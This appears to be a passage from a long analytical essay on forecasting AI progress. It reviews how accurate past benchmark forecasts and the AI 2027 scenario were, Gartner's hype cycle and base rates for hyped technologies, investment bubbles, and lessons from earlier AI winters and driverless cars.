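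A newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has made similar errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages. GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

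The panel may have based its forecasts of METR's time horizon on the trend since 2019 rather than the faster one since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, as in METR's data since 2019. Doubling every 89 days, METR's rate since 2024, would have given about 11 hours. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks. The slower rate already looks too cautious for 2026, though one model is not enough to show that the faster rate is right.

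Forecasters who followed AI closely did better. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people predicted several results for the end of 2025. The organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on the social network X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these medians:

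| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human baseline scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
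| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by much more than ten points. Epoch AI suspects that some people forecast Cybench poorly because they did not extrapolate the existing scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing results that might look dangerous. For SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing, which proved too optimistic.

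The forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, while public concern rose much less than expected. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even from that starting point, the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

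### The pace of the AI 2027 scenario

A scenario can be wrong in many more ways than a forecast for a single benchmark. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of its authors says that the overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

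In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Two of his errors were predicting events too late. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, so it is not an independent assessment.

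His next forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to early 2026 and puts actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted change takes about 18 months. That figure covers only the numerical predictions, and the project judged most of the others to be on pace.

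The predictions differed widely in accuracy, which the single percentage doesn't show. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew roughly as expected, except perhaps for the largest training run.

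The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace of a curve that the AI Futures Project had published, but that curve contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of the curve that the project's model should have produced. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged over categories to keep these from dominating. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

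Progress fell furthest behind the scenario's predictions on how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario's estimate for early 2025 predated METR's experiment, in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The project later decided that this estimate had been too high. By its revised estimate, AI contributed no more at the end of 2025 than the scenario had assumed for the start of the year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score mostly reflects this revision rather than slow improvement. AI's actual contribution still matters a great deal, because the scenario's fast ending depends on AI doing much of the research.

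The scenario places the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. If the 65% pace continued, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing and staff to slow, and its model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030 after adjusting for this. This method assumes that a delay in the early part of the scenario stretches the later part by the same proportion. The 2025 results don't test that assumption because they all concern events before any such transition.

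### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have no comparable track record, because it has not yet arrived by any widely accepted definition. They can only be compared with each other, and they have moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also moved later between 2025 and mid-2026. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

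The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project does, partly because the two groups forecast different things. The panel's definition of general AI requires an AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person, whereas fully automated programming requires this in only one occupation. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

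The panel's low benchmark forecasts count against its view of near-term progress, but not necessarily against long timelines for general AI. Someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still expect general AI to take decades if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. Erdil holds roughly this view.

The available tests found little connection between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their long-term expectations. Among the 421 people who made predictions for 2025, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. The record of short-term forecasts is a good reason to extend a benchmark trend by a year or two, but it gives little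 help in choosing between 2030 and 2050 as the date for general AI.

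## How often hyped technologies succeed

The fifth premise of the twenty-year comparison is that no base rate from comparable technologies outweighs the evidence for continued rapid progress. People who dispute this premise often cite the hype cycle, a model from the research firm Gartner in which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse and then partly recover. They argue that if most technologies never recover from the collapse, AI probably won't either.

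### Four quantities in one curve

Gartner divides the cycle into five phases:

1. In the innovation trigger, early demonstrations of a possible breakthrough bring publicity, often before anyone sells a usable product.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, there are some success stories and many failures.
3. In the trough of disillusionment, interest wanes because trials disappoint, and some producers go out of business.
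4. On the slope of enlightenment, better versions appear and more companies learn where the technology is useful.
5. On the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption takes off.

Since 1995, Gartner has published yearly charts that place new technologies on the hype cycle curve. The blogger and system administrator Gerard traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful to a company's IT department. Fosdick's graph had a separate line for effectiveness, which Gartner's single-line version lacks, and he did not assume that every technology would complete the path.

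It is unclear what that line measures. Gartner (2003) labelled the vertical axis "visibility", but Gartner now describes it as a measure of expectations. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, analysts place a technology on the curve partly by stock market activity, mentions in the media and enquiries from clients. Gartner's descriptions of the later phases also refer to better products and wider use. The curve therefore combines four quantities that can move separately:

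- attention, or how much people talk and read about a technology
- investment, or how much money goes into developing and building it
- technical capability, or what it can do
- adoption, or how many people and companies use it, and for how much of their work

Gerard agrees with one of his readers that the line measures publicity up to the trough and successful use after it. If so, a technology could seem to collapse and recover even if its usefulness had risen steadily.

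The four quantities diverged in the case of electric arc lighting. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and a British company later sold his system in London. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, compares the two cities. The same technology amazed the public in both. But shares in Cleveland's lighting companies were hard to buy because a small circle of wealthy businessmen held them, mostly for the long-term returns. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could speculate with money they did not have. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, shares in Brush's British company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

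London therefore had a bubble, unlike Cleveland. After the crash, Parliament passed a law, backed by gas companies, that slowed the spread of electric lighting. London remained without electric light well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris already had it. The collapse in investment delayed adoption in Britain, even though the lamps worked as well there as anywhere else.

### Attempts to count

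Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's Hype Cycle charts for an article published on LinkedIn in December 2016 and later by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found more than 200 technologies, more than 50 of which appeared in only one year's chart. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, went from early excitement to mainstream use roughly as Gartner's model predicts.

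Mullany describes some entries in the first chart that had very different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became so common that people stopped remarking on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

The charts also missed important technologies or included them late. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared on the chart in 2006, already past the peak and on the slope of enlightenment. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, says that Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He thinks people believe in it because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

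*The Economist* extended this work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimating that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not recover. If both estimates describe the same technologies, and every technology that recovers from the trough counts as completing the cycle, then the fifth that complete it are four-tenths of those that entered the trough. Half of all the technologies must therefore have entered it (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5).

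| Path | Share of all technologies |
|---|---|
| Entered the trough and recovered | 20% |
| Entered the trough and did not recover | 30% |
| Never entered the trough | 50% |

The last group includes technologies that people adopted without a slump and others that faded. The two estimates don't give the number of each, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

Academic reviews have also found that the model fits poorly. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and got results inconsistent with Gartner's reports. They suggest keeping the idea that expectations can peak, fall and recover, but building it into other models of how technologies develop. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner’s Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and found flaws in the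 method and in how Gartner gathers information. They see some benefits in the model but want a mathematical version that researchers can test.

### Weaknesses of the counts

Both Mullany and *The Economist* rely on Gartner's choice of technologies. For its 2016 chart, Gartner (2016) selected from more than 2,000 technologies, focusing on those that showed promise of giving companies a competitive advantage within five to ten years. The counts therefore describe technologies that impressed one firm's analysts. A technology can also leave the chart without having failed, for example because it has become ordinary or because the analysts need the space, so some of the 50 that appeared only once may have succeeded.

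Changes of label cause a similar problem. If analysts drop "personal digital assistant" and later add "smartphone", counting labels gives one technology that vanished and another that succeeded without hype, though many people would call them a single line of development. The same could happen with AI. In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text, images or code, on the way down its hype cycle and AI agents on the way up. Most current agents are generative models with access to tools, so progress in the same models could count as a failure under one label and a success under the other.

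Someone also has to judge whether each technology recovered. In 2006, reports of Microsoft's speech recognition demonstration described an embarrassment on stage, while its engineer claimed 99% accuracy in daily use. Two careful people could easily put the technology in different phases, depending on which account they believed.

Many technologies in the counts may also not have finished their hype cycles, which a Gartner analyst told The Irish Times can last from 10 to 30 years. Suppose five technologies enter the trough every year for twenty years, and 60% of them recover after exactly ten years. By the end, only the 50 that entered in the first decade have had time to recover, and 30 of them have. The failure rate then appears to be 70%, although the true rate is 40%. Unfinished cycles and changed labels both tend to make the record look worse than it is, while Gartner's preference for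 promising technologies probably makes it look better.

### What "six in ten" is conditional on

The six-in-ten figure is the chance of failure for a technology that has already entered the trough. Applying it to a technology that is still rising assumes that the technology is certain to enter the trough. If the probability of entering is p, the chance of entering and never recovering is 0.6 × p, or 30% with the table's p of 50%. The total chance of failure also includes the chance of failing without a trough, which *The Economist*'s two estimates do not provide.

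People also often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a technology in the trough will recover. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) calls the trough "no reason to panic", because nearly every new technology goes through it and the only question is how long it lasts. Gerard has seen people make the same excuse for Bitcoin. He objects that while a technology is in the trough, nobody has evidence that it will recover. Gartner itself now accepts that some innovations become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

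Even a perfect count would be little help in predicting whether capability will keep rising, because these counts measure adoption. A technology can spread for decades after it stops improving. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, but airlines carry many times more passengers. The word "plateau" is easy to misread here because it marks the start of mass use in the hype cycle but the end of growth on an S-curve of capability. For forecasting capability, Nagy and colleagues' cost records of 62 technologies are a much better source of base rates than Gartner's charts.

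### Bubbles around successful inventions

Goldfarb and Kirsch don't use Gartner's charts. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 to find out which attracted a bubble, then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. They call a sharp rise and fall in share prices a bubble if it came with an influx of inexperienced investors and a story that encouraged them to buy.

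They found that bubbles were more likely under four conditions:

- Nobody knew how companies would make money from the technology, or which companies would.
- Investors could buy shares in firms whose fortunes depended closely on it.
- A simple story persuaded many people at once that it would be profitable.
- Inexperienced investors had access to the market.

After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation-related companies sold shares to the public for the first time. The laser and polyester, which were harder to tell exciting stories about, produced no boom and bust.

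None of the four conditions concerns how well the technology works or how fast it is improving. For example, people who bought shares in the Radio Corporation of America at the 1929 peak because they expected radio to become important were right, but they had lost nearly all their money by 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Allowing for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company earned most of its money from television.

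However, this sample cannot provide a success rate for hyped technologies. Goldfarb and Kirsch took their innovations from research on long waves of economic growth, which had selected them because they were important. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* likewise starts from 51 major innovations that companies introduced between 1825 and 2000. Such samples can show how often important inventions attract bubbles, but not how often technologies that attract bubbles turn out to be important. Suppose that 40 out of 50 important inventions had bubbles, and so did 160 ideas that failed. Then 80% of the important inventions had bubbles, but only 20% of the ideas with bubbles were important. Calculating the second percentage would require a list of forgotten failures, which is much harder to compile.

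### AI after its supposed peak

Gartner's June 2024 report and its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* both place generative AI past the peak of inflated expectations. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, the June report also said that investment in AI had reached a new high but that generative AI had mostly not yet delivered the business value people expected.

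Interest in a technology is hard to judge from short-term changes. Traffic to AI websites fell in 2023, and some people took this as a sign that interest had peaked. Researchers quoted in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* suspect university holidays were one cause, since the dip ran from May to September. Traffic rose again once companies released better models, and adoption had kept growing.

If a trough means less investment or slower technical progress, generative AI was not in one. The four largest American spenders planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, and METR's time horizon for the best models more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026.

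Business results give the hype cycle more support. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports Gartner's finding that the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but that fewer than 30% of the people leading AI work thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. This is the kind of disappointment Gartner describes, though it depends on what the executives had hoped for, which may have been unrealistic.

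AI adoption has grown, but far more slowly than benchmark results. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share doubles about every 28 months, while METR's time horizon doubles every three to seven months. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since a share of firms cannot exceed 100%. A firm also counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI occasionally or the whole company depends on it.

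Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The newer uses may not raise earnings, may take time to do so, or may have effects that accountants cannot separate from everything else. The share also counts only whether a company reported any effect, so it would not change if a company's existing gains tripled.

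Software development shows how large gains in capability can produce much smaller gains in results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple model can account for the gap between code and releases. If a share s of the work behind a release is coding, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by a factor of

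1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. The result would therefore make sense if coding were roughly a third of the work and the rest were deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If so, AI could keep improving at coding with little further effect on releases. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56% until AI also sped up the other work. Judging by the downloads, demand may be a further limit, since people may not want more software just because it is easier to write.

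These figures are evidence against the claim that benchmark progress translates directly into economic results. They are much weaker evidence that capability has stopped rising, because adoption can stay slow for years while the technology improves rapidly.

### If investment collapsed

The dot-com crash is the best-known case of investment collapsing in a technology that later succeeded. Goldfarb and Kirsch begin with the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018.

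eToys, an online toy shop, was one of the companies that failed. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although the older chain sold as much in one day of 1999 as eToys did all year. eToys was losing money on purpose to attract customers, and it shut down in March 2001. Its chief executive had predicted that the internet would replace traditional toy shops, and he was largely right. Toys "R" Us filed for bankruptcy in September 2017 after losing customers to general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon.

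The internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash, from about 400 million users in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Investors had been wrong about which companies would profit, how soon and by how much, but this did little to stop people from going online.

A crash in AI investment would not make existing models less capable, although someone would still have to pay to run them. How much it revealed about further progress would depend on its cause. Investors might leave because new models had stopped improving, because competition had driven prices below costs, or because interest rates had risen. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that capability has stalled, and that the chance of a crash is 60% if it has stalled and 30% if it has not. After a crash, the chance of a stall rises from 20% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%, so a stall is still the less likely explanation.

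The internet is a weaker guide to what would happen after a crash. People could go online after 2000 using networks that companies had already built, whereas larger training runs need new money every year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a company that cut its training budget by 80% would need nearly five years to afford its previous largest run again. Better algorithms could shorten the delay, and companies with other profitable businesses might not cut so deeply. But a crash could slow capability growth even if investors had no technical reason to leave. The AI winters, in which funding for AI research collapsed, are a closer precedent for that than the dot-com crash.

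## Earlier AI booms and the choice of comparison class

Most histories count two AI winters. The first set in between 1966 and 1974, and the second began in 1987. How much they weaken the case for continued rapid progress in the present boom depends on what caused them.

### Machine translation and the first winter

Machine translation began with a successful demonstration on 7 January 1954, when researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating simple Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency then paid for about a decade of research. The goal was to turn any Russian technical text into English that read as if an American scientist had written it.

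In 1964 the agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) cites a test in which people read the same Russian physics texts in different translations. With unedited machine output, they understood 29% less than with a human translation and read 21% more slowly. After a person corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. Correction also removed the savings, since the Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human contractors charged $33.

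The programs contained almost no information about the subjects of the texts they translated. The Russian name for guinea pigs literally means "sea piglets", and one system translated it as "the maritime piglets" in an article on space biology. ALPAC saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It also saw little need for machine translation, because the employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

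Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, faults the ALPAC committee for comparing the output of four general systems with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, whose program handled only a small set of sentences. Two of the four systems were still prototypes. The comparison gave the impression that ten years of work had made machine translation worse. But Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money.

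The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. The decline had started earlier. Georgetown received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project closed in 1964. Some of the research remained useful. Linguists had learned from early parsing programs that ordinary sentences are far more ambiguous than they had thought. Computer-made glossaries also helped translators. In a test by the German armed forces, translators without one took 66% longer on average, and those with one made a third fewer errors.

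Adequate machine translation arrived only in the mid-2010s, when companies began to use deep learning for it, according to *The prospect of an AI winter*. People who concluded in 1966 that it was not coming soon were right for nearly fifty years, though many people wrongly concluded that it was hopeless. Victor Yngve, who led the project at MIT, was closest to right when he told ALPAC that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, but that nobody could say when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

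Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review AI as a whole. His survey appeared with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He wrote that most researchers were disappointed with the previous twenty-five years and gave one general reason, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With ten options at each step, for example, a plan of ten steps has ten billion versions, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further.

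Lighthill found that programs did well only when their designers had given them extensive knowledge about one subject. His best example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. He also praised the programming languages AI researchers had developed. Methods meant to work across many subjects had mostly failed, and he thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks.

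John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", criticized Lighthill's survey in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noting that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. The survey still caused British academics and the funding council to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Expert systems and the second winter

The boom of the 1980s built on expert systems, the approach that had worked for Dendral. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to each new case. The best-known commercial example, XCON, chose the components for computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that would reason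 with stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate.

Expert systems failed to scale. Each new product required new rules in XCON, and engineers had to change about half of its thousands of rules every year. Expert systems also lacked the common sense to handle cases their rules didn't cover. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. The Fifth Generation project built working parallel machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary processors were improving so fast. The project also did not deliver the conversation and translation it had promised.

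Rule-based programs survived in business software, where few people called them AI. Neural networks also survived, although in the 1980s they learned slowly and were inaccurate. *The prospect of an AI winter* cites the price of computing and estimates that each dollar spent on a Lisp machine bought one to ten million times less than a billion operations per second. The second winter was therefore partly a failure of neural networks, the method that now works, when nobody could afford to run them at a useful size.

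An AI winter can also harm research unrelated to the disappointment. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and observes that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars did arrive, but much later than their developers promised. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its first Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a course of about 140 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.

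Self-driving cars improved quickly by the available measure, the distance driven between interventions by the safety driver. Google's test cars in California went about 1,200 miles between interventions in 2015 and about 11,000 in 2018, after the project had become the company Waymo. But American traffic has only about one death per 100 million miles, so the cars still needed to improve a great deal even after a ninefold gain in three years. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona.

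Later that year, a news story quoted a prominent supporter of driverless cars saying that companies should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around the cars. Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that if everyone could change their behaviour, they could prevent most road deaths at once, without any driverless cars. He thought companies were more likely to restrict the cars to particular areas than people were to accept poor safety.

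Waymo did restrict them. It opened rides without a safety driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its competing robotaxi company, in December 2024 after spending over $10 billion.

Someone who extrapolated Waymo's mileage between interventions in 2018 would have been right that the cars would keep improving, but could easily have been wrong about when most people would be able to ride in one. Wide use of AI agents may be similarly delayed. METR's main measure requires them to succeed only half the time, which is far too unreliable for much of the work people want to give them.

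### How much two winters can show

Laplace's rule of succession converts a short record into a probability. It assumes that, before any cases are known, every possible frequency of an outcome between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the outcome then occurs in s out of n cases, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Two earlier AI booms ended in winters, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/4 probability that the present boom will too. With no earlier cases the rule would give 1/2, so the two winters raise the estimate by only 25 percentage points. The underlying frequency remains very uncertain, with a 90% range from 37% to 98%.

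The starting assumption matters as much as the cases do. Someone might start out thinking that technology booms usually survive, with as much confidence as if they had seen four booms and only one had ended in a winter. They would put the chance of a winter at 25%. Seeing the next two booms end in winters would raise their estimate to 3/6, or 50%.

The result also depends on how people count:

| Way of counting | Winters | Estimate for the present boom |
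|---|---|---|
| Two AI booms | 2 in 2 | 75% |
| Machine translation as a separate boom | 3 in 3 | 80% |
| Two AI booms, plus driverless cars as a boom without a winter | 2 in 3 | 60% |
| Each year of an AI boom as a separate case | 2 in 38 | 7.5% a year, or 32% within five years |

The last row counts boom years from 1956 to 1973, 1980 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026. It uses the same two winters as the first row, but its result is much lower, mainly because it estimates the chance of a winter by a deadline. An estimate of 75% that a boom will eventually end in a winter is compatible with ten more years of rapid progress.

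These choices are part of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and no formula determines which class to use. The AI boom of 2026 is also a boom in infrastructure investment. EconoFact gives the example of American railway companies, which borrowed heavily to build far more track than the country needed at the time. Many went bankrupt, and a financial panic followed in 1873. But the railways remained and carried more traffic in later decades.

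AI is also a technology with a measured record of improvement. In the cost data that Farmer and Lafond collected, 53 of 66 technologies had clearly become cheaper over the whole series. By Laplace's rule, the next technology has a 79% chance of doing the same, which is about as strong a reason for optimism as the two AI winters are for pessimism.

Another comparison class is past attempts to build human-level AI. In 2018 Brooks argued against expecting success soon, since thousands of researchers had already been working on it for 62 years. If each year counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives a 1/64 chance of success in the next year and a 24% chance over the next twenty years. This assumes that an attempt in 1960, when a computer had a few kilobytes of memory, was as likely to succeed as one in 2018.

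A comparison class is more useful when the causes of its outcomes are also present in the new case. Machine translation lost its funding because the output was worse than human work and no cheaper, and because a few government agencies provided nearly all of the money. Expert systems failed because their rules were expensive to maintain and did not transfer to new subjects. If these causes are absent now, the two winters are weaker evidence about the present boom than the 3/4 figure implies.

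Comparisons with earlier booms must also involve the same outcome. An AI winter is a fall in funding, whereas the fifth premise is about capability. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, including during the second winter. However, they were cheap to develop, unlike today's leading models.

### Hanson's and Schubert's arguments

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that the current boom looked no different to an outsider from earlier ones. He listed booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 70s, and in the 1990s, and said that in each one people mainly pointed to impressive demonstrations as evidence. The latest example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he accepted was a bigger step than usual but no bigger than some others in seventy years of computing. His list differs from the usual one, since most histories place a winter in the early 1990s,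 which again shows how much the number of booms depends on who counts them.

Hanson also argued that a sudden arrival is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small steps. If researchers have taken decades to get halfway, they probably won't cover the other half in five years. This reasoning depends on how far they still have to go, which his own survey shows is hard to judge.

He had made an economic version of the argument in December 2016, in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He imagined a new pipe technology that costs so much per metre that it is worth using only for the largest pipes. It would produce dramatic demonstrations but small economic gains, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He thought machine learning looked similar. He quoted an expert as saying that most firms that thought they wanted advanced AI really needed linear regression, a simple statistical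 method, on tidier data.

Based on this view, Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He lost, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020). One lost bet does not refute his general view, but this one was about customer revenue, which he considers a better sign of progress than demonstrations.

Hanson had asked for a concrete outside view that predicted advanced AI soon. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, offers something close to one. He says that cautious people prefer measured trends to speculation, and that this once favoured long timelines because there was little to measure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used real data on computing, but its dates varied by decades depending on whether she compared training to a human lifetime, evolution or another biological process. METR's time horizons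 now directly measure what AI systems can do, and AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay for. Schubert concludes that people who expect very long timelines now bear the burden of proof, because they have to assume that these trends will slow dramatically.

He accepts that METR's tasks are unusually well defined and that long timelines remain possible. He also discusses a survey in which economists predicted annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050 even if AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. He gives the survey less weight than the trends because he doubts that the respondents fully grasped that scenario.

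One of his readers, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that extending a trend without a causal explanation is "mysticism". She mentioned a joke chart from *The Economist* that extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to predict the first 14-bladed model. She added that growing revenue is compatible with an investment bubble and with AI that is profitable but narrow.

Her demand for an explanation is reasonable, and researchers can partly meet it because they know the main causes of AI's gains. But one of those causes, the growth in spending, cannot last. The explanation therefore supports Schubert's extrapolation for the next few years, but also Bouchard's doubts about extending it much further.

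### What is new in the present boom

Revenue is the clearest difference. The agencies that paid for machine translation research were also its main intended users, and they found the output barely useful. Another of Schubert's readers calculated that Anthropic tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 80-fold a year, and that its annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in early May. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Growth from May to July was therefore still about fivefold a year, but far slower than in the first quarter.

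AI revenue has grown rapidly before, however. By common estimates, the AI industry of the 1980s grew from a few million dollars a year at the start of the decade to billions by 1988, when the second AI winter had already begun. Also, some of today's customers are start-ups that pay with investors' money. Revenue shows that people find the models useful now, but it is weaker evidence that sales will keep growing.

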